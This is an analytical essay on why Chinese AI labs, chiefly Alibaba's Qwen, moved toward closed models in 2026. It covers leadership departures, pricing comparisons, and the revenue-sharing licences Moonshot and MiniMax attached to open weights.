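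That week, TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba, sources say* (2026) connected the resignation with plans to reorganise the model teams at Tongyi Lab, the research arm that contained Qwen. KrASIA reported that Lin had wanted since 2025 to bring the work on language, images, video and code closer together. The lab instead planned to divide Qwen into separate groups for pre-training, post-training, visual understanding and image generation, and to merge these with other teams. Lin would presumably have lost the unified team he had been trying to build.

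Hao Zhou, a researcher from Google DeepMind, had joined the lab and reported directly to Zhou Jingren. Willison had heard that Hao Zhou was taking over all of Qwen, but couldn't confirm it. KrASIA reported that his role was still under discussion and that many employees expected him to lead post-training. Yu held that job, which may be why he left when he did.

At noon on March 4, Wu and other executives held an emergency meeting with the Qwen staff. They described the changes as an expansion that had nothing to do with internal politics, and Jiang Fang, the chief people officer, admitted that they had communicated badly. Some employees asked why outside start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Alibaba's own researchers did not have enough. Zhou Jingren attributed this to historical factors.

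The business with the start-ups suggests a simpler answer. Alibaba earns money immediately from a chip it leases to a customer, but it may never be able to trace any earnings to a chip it uses to train an open model. Management could therefore see Lin's team as expensive while the team thought it was short of resources, and both could be right. The complaint supports the Financial Times's account of a dispute over resources, although it comes from the other side.

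Rivals overtook Qwen at coding just before Lin resigned, which is consistent with the argument that he failed because Qwen fell behind. But Qwen employees had told 36Kr that limited computing power and infrastructure support were slowing their work. Qwen may have fallen behind because of the team's interest in open source, as a manager might argue, or because of the shortage of chips, as a researcher might. The public evidence doesn't settle which mattered more.

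The weakest explanation for Lin's resignation is that Alibaba had decided to stop giving models away. Alibaba kept its Max models closed throughout 2025, when Lin was running the team, so he had worked with a mix of free and paid models for more than a year. In an email on March 5, Wu promised that Alibaba would "continue to adhere to its open-source model strategy", China Daily reported. Wu may have been trying to calm the staff, and his promise left plenty of room to close individual models, but it makes it hard to treat the resignation as proof that Alibaba had already decided to abandon free models.

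The reorganisation is the best-supported immediate cause. Reporters heard about it at the time from people close to the team, and it helps explain why Yu resigned too. The cost of open models and the poor coding results may be why managers wanted to reorganise. None of this explains Hui's departure, which came before the new year releases and well before the March reorganisation. The Financial Times lists him alongside Lin but gives no separate reason for his leaving.

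Zhou Jingren was also less of a newcomer than the Financial Times suggested when it wrote that Alibaba had "brought in a business veteran". Lin's lab already reported to him before the resignation. Pan and Chen of Reuters reported that a staff letter on March 5 confirmed he would continue to lead it. An Alipay engineer quoted in the Financial Times article called him "highly technical". Alibaba had lost its leading advocate of open models, but Zhou was already in charge of the team when it was releasing them.

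### Token Hub

On March 16 Wu announced a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, and put himself in charge of it. It combined Tongyi Lab with the model-as-a-service (MaaS) business, the Qwen app, the workplace agent Wukong and a unit for new AI products. This put the researchers who trained the models in the same group as the people who sold them. Wu tasked the group with creating, delivering and applying tokens. Sun (2026), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, compared the lab's new position to that of a power plant.

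Wu gave analysts a technical reason for this. He said earlier models learned largely from fixed collections of text, but improving an agent requires data from people using it for real work, so the model team needs to be close to the applications. Alibaba (2026) later gave a more commercial reason, saying it had set up Token Hub to "sharpen its focus" on MaaS. The two reasons are compatible, and neither requires closed weights, although Alibaba can get data from customers on its own service that it doesn't get from people who download a model and run it elsewhere.

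When an analyst asked Wu to rank market share, model quality and consumer use, he put model quality first, arguing that only the strongest models would attract applications to Alibaba's platform. A research team obsessed with benchmarks might say much the same. Wu differed from the team's critics mainly in wanting the best model to bring customers to Alibaba's own service.

Alibaba then took further control of the researchers' resources. An April 8 memo turned Tongyi Lab into a business unit under Zhou, who also became chief AI architect, while Li Feifei became Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). Chen reported in *Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu to Head Firm’s New AI Steering Committee* that a new committee under Wu would allocate computing power and staff across the company. The committee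 could have resolved the complaint that start-ups got chips more easily, depending on how much it gave to research.

The company also needed money. Its net income had fallen 66 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, and revenue from merchants' fees and advertising on its Chinese shopping sites had grown by only 1 per cent. Alibaba attributed the squeeze on cash chiefly to "quick commerce", its heavily subsidised business delivering meals and groceries, so AI was not the main cause. In March Alibaba raised prices for cloud and storage services by as much as 34 per cent (Ding, 2026, *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*). By April 2 it had released three closed models in three days.

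### The $100 billion target

On the March 19 earnings call, Wu set a target for Alibaba to surpass "$100 billion in combined cloud and AI external revenue, including MaaS" within five years. External revenue excludes what Alibaba's own businesses pay the cloud division, which was more than 25% of the division's revenue in the following quarter. The target includes chip leasing and ordinary cloud computing, so it covers much more than Qwen.

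Wu's wording could mean a total over five years, but he was talking about annual revenue. An analyst asked what compound growth rate the target implied, and Wu suggested working it out on a calculator. (The interpreter turned the analyst's dollars into yuan. In yuan the target would have been easy, since Alibaba Cloud had already passed 100 billion in the first eleven months of its financial year.)

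Those eleven months give a starting point. At the same pace, external cloud revenue for the full year would be about 109 billion yuan, or $15.8 billion. The annual growth needed to reach $100 billion five years later is

(100 ÷ 15.8)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.45,

or about 45 per cent, which is also Caixin's figure. Starting from the higher revenue of the March quarter brings it down to about 42 per cent. The true requirement may be slightly lower again, because the target can include AI products sold outside the cloud division and the starting figure doesn't.

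External cloud revenue had grown by 35 per cent in the latest quarter when Wu announced the target. Five more years at that rate would take Alibaba to about $71 billion. Growth rose to 40 per cent in the next quarter, but that rate would produce only $85 billion. Wu expected growth to be uneven and counted on MaaS to become the cloud division's largest product.

He also expected growth from companies that wanted to train and run models privately, for security or other reasons, and from the ordinary computing that agents need while they work. Private customers would still rent infrastructure from Alibaba, and many would want weights they could install on it, so Alibaba had a use for open models even under the new plan. But the sales staff now had a quota for tokens. After the fivefold increase due by the end of May, Alibaba wanted token revenue to reach thirty times its early-April level by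 the end of the year.

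## The closed releases of April 2026 and the funding explanation

Two weeks after Eddie Wu put Qwen's researchers in the same group as the people selling tokens, Alibaba began releasing models without downloadable weights. Qwen3.5-Omni, which takes in text, images, sound and video and can answer in speech, came out on March 30, 2026. Alibaba had published the weights of the previous Omni model, but LLM Reference's *Qwen3.5-Omni Models by Alibaba* lists Qwen3.5-Omni as proprietary, with prices starting at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens.

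Qwen3.6-Plus, a language model for programming and agents, followed on April 2 and ran only on Alibaba's servers. Caixin's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6-Plus AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) lists its price as 2 yuan (about $0.29) per million input tokens and 12 yuan (about $1.74) per million output tokens. On April 20 Alibaba previewed a larger model, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, which Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* describes as a "hosted proprietary model". It cost $1.30 per million input tokens and $7.80 per million output tokens, according to Own Your Mind's *Three Bets on Open Weights* (2026).

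In April Alibaba withheld the weights of Plus, the tier below Max, whereas in February it had published the weights of its leading Qwen3.5 models as well as the small ones. The Max preview was also closed, but this was not new, because Alibaba had never published the weights of a Max model.

Zhipu had moved first, releasing GLM-5-Turbo, a version of its open flagship GLM-5 adapted for agents, in mid-March. GMT8 Press' *Adjustment of the prices of some products* (2026) calls it Zhipu's first closed model since 2025 and puts its price 20 per cent above GLM-5's. OpenRouter's *GLM 5 Turbo* lists it at $1.20 and $4.00. VentureBeat found it on OpenRouter at launch for $0.96 and $3.20, a fifth less, which looks like an introductory discount. Zhipu said it would use what it learned from Turbo in its next open model, but VentureBeat pointed out that this was not a promise to publish Turbo itself.

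### The end of free Qwen Code

Alibaba also stopped giving away computing. Qwen Code is a programming agent that runs on a user's machine and sends its requests to a model elsewhere. When Qwen3.6-Plus came out, Alibaba offered every Qwen Code user 1,000 free calls a day, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus*. Eleven days later it cut the limit to 100, according to Qwen's project notes, and on April 15 it ended the free service. In *Is Qwen Code Still Free?*, Sean quotes the developers' explanation on GitHub that they wanted to "better manage the free tier usage and costs".

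Those costs could be large. An agent that made all 1,000 calls in a day, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500 each time, would use 20 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens. At the list price of Qwen3.6-Plus, that would cost 46 yuan a day, or about $200 a month. Most users presumably stayed well below the limit, and Alibaba's own costs were lower than its prices.

This was a different decision from closing a model's weights, though news coverage conflated the two. The Qwen Code program remained free and open source. Users could connect it to an open Qwen model on their own computers, or pay for a hosted one. Qwen recommended OpenRouter and Fireworks among the replacements, so Alibaba was willing to send some users to other companies if it no longer had to pay for their computing.

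### What the labs opened the same month

On April 8 Zhipu released GLM-5.1 under the MIT licence. Alibaba kept its promise to release the weights of smaller Qwen3.6 models, publishing Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on April 16 and Qwen3.6-27B on April 22. Alibaba Cloud announced that the first was also for sale on Alibaba's platform as Qwen3.6-Flash.

Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on April 20, the same day Alibaba previewed its closed Max model. K2.6 has a modified MIT licence. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* explains that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model but don't have to pay for it.

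DeepSeek released V4 four days later in two sizes, Pro and Flash, both under the MIT licence. Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought made it the largest open-weight model yet.

| Released in 2026 | Model | Weights | Developer's price per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | GLM-5-Turbo (Zhipu) | Closed | $1.20 and $4.00 |
| March 30 | Qwen3.5-Omni (Alibaba) | Closed | From $0.10 and $0.80 |
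| April 2 | Qwen3.6-Plus (Alibaba) | Closed | About $0.29 and $1.74 |
| April 8 | GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | Open, MIT | $1.40 and $4.40 |
| April 16 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | Open, Apache 2.0 | – |
| April 20 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview (Alibaba) | Closed | $1.30 and $7.80 |
| April 20 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | Open, modified MIT | $0.95 and $4.00 |
| April 22 | Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | Open, Apache 2.0 | – |
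| April 24 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open, MIT | $1.74 and $3.48 |
| April 24 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Open, MIT | $0.14 and $0.28 |

Four of these labs released a new flagship in April, and only Alibaba kept its flagship's weights private. The claim that Chinese labs were going closed therefore fit Alibaba but fit Moonshot and DeepSeek poorly. It was partly true of Zhipu, which sold a specialised closed model alongside open flagships.

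*China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, which ChinaTalk published the week after Qwen3.6-Plus came out, gave other examples. Two were closed video generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0. ByteDance had always kept its main products closed, so Seedance doesn't show a change of course. Baidu is a better example, because it released older Ernie models openly but kept Ernie 5.0 closed. The article also mentioned Tencent's closed Hunyuan models, though according to a reader's comment under it, Tencent released an open preview of Hunyuan 3 within weeks.

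MiniMax fits neither description. It put the weights of M2.7 online, and researchers can use them freely, but ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026) records that commercial users need the company's written permission. This includes hosts that want to sell the model.

### ChinaTalk's argument

ChinaTalk had a short answer to why the labs were closing their models: they need to make money. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

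1. Training models and serving users are expensive.
2. Chinese labs have far less capital than American ones.
3. The Chinese state pays for chips, but not for open models.
4. Small open models can't pay for computing clusters that draw a gigawatt of power.
5. Therefore the labs have to sell closed models.

Models are expensive to train, but a lab can leave much of the cost of serving them to outside hosts by publishing the weights. High serving costs are therefore partly a reason to stay open.

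Costs also depend on how good the model has to be. ChinaTalk conceded that a lab might make an "also-ran" model quite cheaply with distillation, which means training it on the output of a better model. DeepSeek focused on efficiency. V4-Pro needs only 27 per cent as much computation per token as its predecessor when handling a million tokens of text, according to the DeepSeek paper that Willison quotes. In the same paper, DeepSeek estimates that V4 is about three to six months behind the best American models. A lab needs much less money if it accepts that gap than if it tries to close it.

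### How short of money the labs were

ChinaTalk wrote that China's funding for AI is "orders of magnitude smaller" than America's, and gave three comparisons. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, once put $20 million into the young Alibaba, but has put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Investors from the Gulf states have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Western venture capital, which ChinaTalk describes as six times the size of China's, goes only to American labs.

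The Gulf figures differ by a factor of 150, or about two orders of magnitude, but the venture capital figures differ only by a factor of six. SoftBank's enormous bet is weak evidence of what others will pay for, because it is a single company. American labs clearly had much more money, but these comparisons don't establish how much more.

All three also count only money from outside investors, which matters most to start-ups. Alibaba could also draw on its own profits. It had committed 380 billion yuan, around $52 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, a figure repeated by Claw Times. Even after its profits fell, a company with that budget could afford to train open models. Alibaba chose to spend its money in ways that would earn more of it back, which is roughly the Financial Times's account too.

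The start-ups fit the funding argument even less well. Moonshot and DeepSeek had no cloud business to support them, yet both published their best models. Moonshot had raised more than $1.2 billion in its latest two funding rounds, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). That is twelve times what ChinaTalk says the Gulf investors put into MiniMax and Zhipu together, but still little by American standards. If a shortage of capital forced labs to close their models, Moonshot should have closed K2.6 before Alibaba closed Qwen3.6-Plus.

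Perhaps shortage leads different companies to make different choices. Alibaba could offer a closed model to the thousands of cloud customers it already had, while a start-up without a sales force still needed the attention that an open release brings.

### Chips from the state and a gigawatt of power

ChinaTalk contrasted the hundreds of billions that the Chinese state had invested in chip hardware with the little it had done to support labs. The contrast is sound, but the two kinds of spending are connected, since a chip maker needs good models that run on its chips. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reported that V4 had "full support" from Huawei. A reader of ChinaTalk added that engineers at the Beijing Academy of AI had adapted V4 to eight kinds of Chinese chip on the day of its release, which they could do only because they had the weights. (The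 same reader got V4's licence wrong, so the number may need checking.) Officials who care mainly about hardware therefore have a reason to like open models, but none of this funds the labs, which was ChinaTalk's point.

The claim about gigawatt clusters is true, but it doesn't explain the turn to closed models. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A cluster drawing that much power all year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, and at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $525 million. Moonshot's annualized revenue had only recently passed $100 million. But selling closed models wouldn't have covered the bill either. If Alibaba's token revenue was running at about 1.6 billion yuan a year in early April, as its sales targets suggest, it would have covered less than half the cost of the electricity, before any spending on chips.

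ChinaTalk also compared small open models with large closed ones, and so left out the large open models that Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek were selling. Moonshot's K2.6 has a trillion parameters, so most people who use it will pay a company to host it, and some of them will pay Moonshot.

### Does closing a model bring in more money?

ChinaTalk's conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a lab earns more from a model if it keeps the weights. Not all customers who lose access to an open model become customers of the developer, so the premise may be false even though a closed model has only one seller.

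Suppose 100 companies use a lab's open model. Thirty buy it from the lab, and 70 use other hosts or run it themselves. The lab then closes the next version. If the original 30 stay and 15 of the 70 start buying from the lab, it has 45 paying customers instead of 30. If the other 55 switch to a rival's open model, the lab loses no revenue, because they weren't paying it. However, some of the original 30 may have found the model only because so many other people were using it. If the lab eventually loses 15 of those customers because it closed the model, it is back to 30 paying customers and has much less influence than before.

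GLM-5-Turbo shows how a closed model is supposed to capture customers. Fireworks, Together, DeepInfra and several other hosts sold the open GLM-5 on OpenRouter, but only Zhipu sold Turbo, so it received all the revenue from Turbo requests, less any fee OpenRouter took. Zhipu also controlled the quality of the service. VentureBeat reported that Turbo's attempts to use software tools failed 0.67 per cent of the time, compared with 2.33 to 6.41 per cent for GLM-5, depending on the host. Some of the difference was probably due to the model, but the spread among hosts running the same GLM-5 weights suggests that a careless host can make an open model look worse than it is. Keeping the model closed avoids that problem.

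There was also some evidence of demand. ChinaTalk noted that Anthropic had estimated it gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" when it cut off Chinese users. Those customers had been willing to pay for a closed model and now needed a different one, but they had been paying for Claude, which was better than anything Alibaba sold.

People inside the labs also thought closed models would make more money. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites Moonshot technicians, interviewed on a visit to China in May, who said the company's researchers preferred open source. Its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models but had evidently not persuaded the company.

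The trouble for Alibaba was the competition. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into one score. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* gives 54 for K2.6, and 52 for both DeepSeek V4-Pro and the closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. Take the customer from the earlier example, who sends a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back:

| Model | Weights | Score | Monthly bill |
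|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed | 52 | $2,860 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, full price | Open | 52 | $2,436 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 54 | $1,750 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, launch discount | Open | 52 | $609 |

DeepSeek's 75 per cent discount was due to end on May 5, but Fortune found the discounted output price still in place in July. An Alibaba customer could therefore pay more than four times as much for a model that scored no better than DeepSeek's. Own Your Mind argued that a lab that closes its best model needs that model to be at the frontier, and Alibaba's ranked twelfth. One score doesn't capture everything a business cares about, and companies already on Alibaba Cloud might have paid extra to avoid moving, but few others seem likely to have done so.

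Qwen3.6-Plus was a more plausible product. The same customer would have paid about $640 a month for it, so Alibaba was evidently not keeping the weights closed to charge high prices. Alibaba was also competing with its own free models. In the company's tests, one of these, Qwen3.6-27B, tied with Claude Opus 4.5, a leading American model from late 2025, on a set of command-line tasks, though it was slightly worse at fixing software bugs.

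Meanwhile, labs were raising prices on open models. Zhipu charged more for the open GLM-5.1 than for the closed GLM-5-Turbo. It had raised the price of its programming subscription by 30 per cent the week it released GLM-5 in February, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Moonshot charged $0.95 per million input tokens for K2.6, up 58 per cent from $0.60 for K2.5.

ChinaTalk also thought closed models would help labs "hook investors". But Zhipu's shares rose 34 per cent on the day it opened the weights of GLM-5, and Yicai Global (2026) reported a 12 per cent rise on the morning it opened those of GLM-5.1. Open weights did not deter investors, who may just have been pleased that Zhipu had a better model and could charge more for it.

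These price rises show that a lab can charge more for a model without closing it. They don't prove that Zhipu and Moonshot earned as much as they would have from closed models. The new models were better than the old ones and demand from agents was growing quickly, so without other hosts the labs might have raised prices further or sold more at the same price.

### Objections at the time

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, responded to Alibaba's closed models in a piece that the Taipei Times reprinted later in April. She agreed that giving models away doesn't pay for training them, and that closing the best ones was a way out of China's price war. Developers were worried because Qwen accounted for more than half of the world's open-model downloads, but Thorbecke thought it was too early to treat Alibaba as typical of Chinese labs.

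Thorbecke also thought that China would lose more than it saved by abandoning open models. The American start-up Cursor, worth $29.3 billion, had just admitted that it built part of its new programming model on Kimi K2.5. A partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that 80 per cent of the start-ups that pitched to the firm and used open-source AI were using Chinese models. Thorbecke therefore thought that labs would probably mix open and closed releases, and that DeepSeek's next model would be the real test. DeepSeek published V4 soon afterwards.

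The weakness of this argument is that it rests mainly on benefits to China, while ChinaTalk was writing about companies. China gains influence when American start-ups build on Kimi, and Chinese researchers can learn from each other's models. Moonshot gains some fame and perhaps some customers, but a policy that is good for the country can still lose money for the company that has to carry it out.

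A commenter on the ChinaTalk article agreed with it about the direction of change but expected the change to be slower, taking years. The commenter described the closures as "the first blip in a long, slow transition" to a mix of open and closed models, and thought China might go on producing far more open models than the United States. The commenter is probably Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, because a later comment refers to "Nathan's framing" and Lawfare lists Lambert as a past guest on ChinaTalk's podcast.

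That later comment, written after DeepSeek V4 came out, went further, describing Moonshot's approach as "Open weights for distribution. Closed inference for margin." Moonshot did use open weights for distribution, but its inference wasn't closed, because K2.6's licence let any host sell the model as long as large products gave credit. If Moonshot kept a good margin, it was because customers preferred its service or because other hosts were slow or short of chips, and neither advantage was certain to last.

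Zhipu had arguably planned for a mix of open and closed models from the start. The Strategist reports that in May 2025, ten months before GLM-5-Turbo, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie wrote in People's Daily that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs". In July 2026, The Strategist concluded that only Alibaba had opened its flagship models and then stepped back from doing so, but this seems to overlook Baidu.

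### Two forecasts

ChinaTalk predicted that even a "mindblowing" DeepSeek V4 would not change the business reality for other labs. V4 was good but not mindblowing, so its release didn't fully test the prediction. DeepSeek's success didn't give Alibaba or Zhipu any money to train open models, but it did change their business. The article treated V4 as possible good publicity for open source and overlooked that it would also be a very cheap competitor to closed models. After April 24, customers who thought Qwen3.6-Max-Preview was too expensive had V4 as another option.

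The other forecast was that Beijing would do "probably not much" about the closures and would not spend the billions needed to subsidise open models. No such subsidy had appeared by the summer. But Beijing showed its preference more cheaply in July 2026, when Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On July 19 Alibaba said that its next large Qwen model would be open, and The Strategist called Xi's speech the likely reason. On a podcast from his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert described the speech as a direct commitment to openness and Alibaba's decision as a big change.

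It is less clear how much Xi had committed to. The Strategist pointed out that the slogan dates from 2017 and can cover research, data and software as well as models. In a statement, the chair of a meeting at the same conference asked governments to respect companies' choices about intellectual property. Reuters had reported that month that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would be difficult to enforce if anyone could download the models.

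## Open weights with a charge for large hosts, May to August 2026

Alibaba kept selling closed flagship models after April. In May it launched Qwen3.7-Max in Singapore, and Computer Weekly's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.7 Max at inaugural Singapore conference* describes it as a proprietary model with more than a trillion parameters. Alibaba charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. A customer who sends a billion tokens a month and receives 200 million would pay $4,000, compared with $2,860 for April's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview.

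Alibaba had a better case for charging this time because Qwen3.7-Max was the top Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's combined score, at 56.6, ahead of the open Kimi K2.6 (54) and DeepSeek V4-Pro (52). Qwen3.7-Plus followed, also closed, at $0.40 and $1.60, according to The Executive Brief's *Alibaba’s $0.40 Qwen moves closed, multimodal AI closer to every workflow*. Alibaba doesn't seem to have published any smaller Qwen3.7 models alongside them. Qwen's release log for its open language models has no entries between April 22 and August 12.

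The lead lasted about two months. On July 16 Moonshot began selling Kimi K3, which it said performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). By August, Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index, and K3 scored 60 to Qwen3.7-Max's 47. Moonshot had also promised to publish K3's weights.

### Eleven days as the only seller

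Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company made later ones open, according to Interconnected. Moonshot was the only seller of K3 for eleven days, then published the weights on July 27.

A short delay can bring in some money. Suppose 1,000 customers with the $3,200 monthly bill from the earlier example start using a model on its first day. The lab clears $1,200 a month on each, so it makes about $440,000 in eleven days without competition from other hosts. That isn't much for a company that had raised more than $2 billion in May. The delay is worth more if customers connect their software to the lab's API in those first days and never switch to another host.

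Moonshot couldn't take full advantage of the delay because it didn't have enough chips. It had to temporarily stop accepting new customers during the rush after the launch, so some people who wanted K3 that week couldn't buy it from anyone.

The delay also gave Moonshot time to negotiate with other hosts. Willison found seven hosts selling K3 on the day of the release. Any that belonged to a group with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needed an agreement first, so Moonshot had probably signed agreements with some of them before July 27.

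Zhipu tried a different kind of delay. On August 20 it anonymously released a free model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, a programming agent. Six days later Zhipu revealed that the model was its own and published the weights as GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, according to AGI-Signal (2026), writing for TMTPost in *免费的代价* ("The price of free"). By then more than 500,000 people had tried it without knowing that it was Chinese. Zhipu paid for all the computing and earned nothing from the test itself, but many developers already liked the model when the weights came out.

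### What the Kimi K3 licence requires

Much of the K3 licence is like the MIT licence. It lets anyone copy, change, run or sell the model for free if they keep the copyright notice, but it also sets conditions for large companies. The full text is in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*.

A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it or an affiliate runs a model-as-a-service business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. The licence counts revenue from all sources, although AGI-Signal takes the threshold to mean revenue from model services alone. A supermarket chain with a tiny subsidiary selling access to models would therefore need an agreement before the subsidiary could sell access to K3.

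The licence defines model-as-a-service as letting outsiders run or fine-tune a model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes products in which the model works only inside particular features or a harness (the software that connects a model to tools). It also excludes services that only pass requests to another host, as OpenRouter does.

A company that meets both conditions needs the agreement before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose", not only before it sells access to K3. Amazon, for example, sells access to models through its cloud, so it would need Moonshot's agreement to put K3 in a shopping assistant.

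There are two exemptions. Companies of any size can use K3 internally, as long as they don't make the model or its output available to outsiders. They can also use it through Moonshot's own service or a "certified inference partner" without signing anything further, so a large company that doesn't want to negotiate can buy access to K3 from a host that has already negotiated.

| User | Separate agreement? |
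|---|---|
| A bank with $5 billion in revenue that runs K3 for its own staff | No |
| A software company with $500 million in revenue and no model-as-a-service business that uses K3 to check contracts | No |
| A new host with $3 million in revenue | No |
| A marketplace that passes requests to other hosts | No |
| A cloud company with $900 million in revenue that sells K3 by the token | Yes |
| The same cloud company, using K3 only in its customer-service software | Yes |

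Some cases are less clear. A general chatbot that runs on K3 is a product for end users, but they can ask it for anything, so it is hard to say whether the model is confined to particular features.

The licence doesn't mention GPU leasing. If a bank rents chips from a cloud company and installs K3 for its own staff, Moonshot presumably gets nothing, because the bank's use is internal and the cloud company is renting out hardware. The charge therefore falls on token sales, which Alibaba was trying to expand, and not on the older business of renting out chips.

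The K3 licence also requires a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. The same exemptions apply, so a big app can avoid showing the name by buying K3 from Moonshot.

The licence for Kimi K2 had only one special condition, which concerned branding. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces the licence and classes it as permissive. Moonshot no longer calls its licence "modified MIT", and Willison credited the company for describing K3 as "open weight" rather than "open source".

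### Where the 30 per cent came from

Under the K3 licence, a host that passes the $20 million threshold has to negotiate a price with Moonshot, as the licence doesn't set a percentage. According to AGI-Signal, people commonly misread it as giving Moonshot an automatic 30 per cent above the threshold.

The figure comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. One source said that Moonshot asked partners for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from the model, according to *跟进Kimi K3分成模式，消息称阿里巴巴拟向开源模型大客户收费* (Ifeng Tech [凤凰网科技], 2026), which summarised the agency's August 7 report. Lü reported that the share varied by case. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* calls 30 per cent a negotiating position, at least in Moonshot's talks with the largest American cloud companies.

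Moonshot signed agreements, though the percentages aren't public. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, disclosed a revenue-sharing deal in a regulatory filing in July. Paddy Srinivasan, the chief executive of the American cloud company DigitalOcean, confirmed a commercial agreement but wouldn't give details. He compared it to the "freemium" model that open-source software companies use, in which the basic product is free and some customers pay.

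### MiniMax's licence and "paid weights"

MiniMax set a similar threshold six weeks before Moonshot. It published the weights of its M3 model on June 12, according to AGI-Signal. The licence allows free non-commercial use, but companies must get MiniMax's written authorisation if their products or services using M3 bring in more than $20 million a year. Smaller commercial users must instead notify MiniMax with one email. All commercial users must display "Built with MiniMax M3".

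This was looser than the licence for M2.7, which required written permission for any commercial use. Users on Hugging Face thanked MiniMax for listening to their complaints, although one objected that the definition of commercial use was still ambiguous. The definition covers any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage", which might include a factory using M3 only to plan its own production. Moonshot's exemption for internal use is much clearer.

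MiniMax and Moonshot also count revenue differently. MiniMax charges for products that earn a lot, whoever makes them, while Moonshot charges large companies that sell access to models. A software company that earns $30 million a year from a contract-checking product built on M3 needs authorisation from MiniMax. If it used K3 instead and had no model-as-a-service business, it would need nothing from Moonshot. A large cloud company that earns only $1 million from selling access to either model would need an agreement with Moonshot, but would just have to notify MiniMax and display the name.

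Goldman Sachs called this approach "paid weights". In late July the bank told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might start charging cloud platforms for the right to host their models. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) explains that this would let the labs earn money from wide use while keeping the weights open. Dina wrote that anyone could still host K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for free. This was true of GLM-5.2 but not of K3, whose licence Moonshot had published the day before.

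Unlike Moonshot, Zhipu charged large hosts nothing when it released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence in August. The size of the models may explain the difference. Few companies can run a model as big as K3, so Moonshot has only a few hosts to negotiate with. Many more could run a small model like Flash, and a fee would be harder to collect from them. AGI-Signal offers a different explanation, that Zhipu earns most of its money from its own API and so wants its models to spread as widely as possible and bring users back, while a lab that depends on other hosts has to protect itself in the licence. But the same article says that Moonshot also gets more than 70 per cent of its revenue from its API, so the source of revenue doesn't explain why the licences differ.

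### Why share the sale?

In the $3,200 example, a 30 per cent share gives the lab $960 a month, compared with $1,200 if it serves the customer itself. The lab makes $240 less, but it can use the chips it would have needed, which cost $2,000 a month, to serve another customer or train its next model.

Suppose 300 such customers want a model, but the lab has enough chips to serve only 100. It clears $120,000 a month from them. If the model is closed, the other 200 have to go to a competitor. If the weights are open under a permissive licence, other hosts serve the 200 and the lab still makes no more than $120,000. With a 30 per cent share, it also gets $192,000 from the hosts, for a total of $312,000.

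Closing a model therefore does little for a lab that can't serve the customers it already has. Moonshot was roughly in this position in July, when it had to turn people away. American hosts could also reach customers who avoid Chinese servers. By September, K3 was available through more than ten outside providers, including Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten. According to AGI-Signal, most had bought computing power and ran the model themselves, so Moonshot got servers around the world without paying for them.

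A revenue share also makes it harder for hosts to undercut the lab. A host with costs of $2,000 can charge just above that if it pays no fee. If it has to give the lab 30 per cent of its revenue, it needs to charge at least $2,857 to cover the same costs, because 70 per cent of $2,857 is $2,000.

| Lab's share | Lab receives on $3,200 | Host clears on $3,200 | Lowest price at which the host breaks even |
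|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| 10 per cent | $320 | $880 | $2,222 |
| 20 per cent | $640 | $560 | $2,500 |
| 30 per cent | $960 | $240 | $2,857 |

This may be why most of the hosts Willison found were charging the same as Moonshot. It also makes the delayed release more useful to the lab, because customers who know the weights are coming in eleven days have little reason to wait for a cheaper host if hosts can't afford to charge much less.

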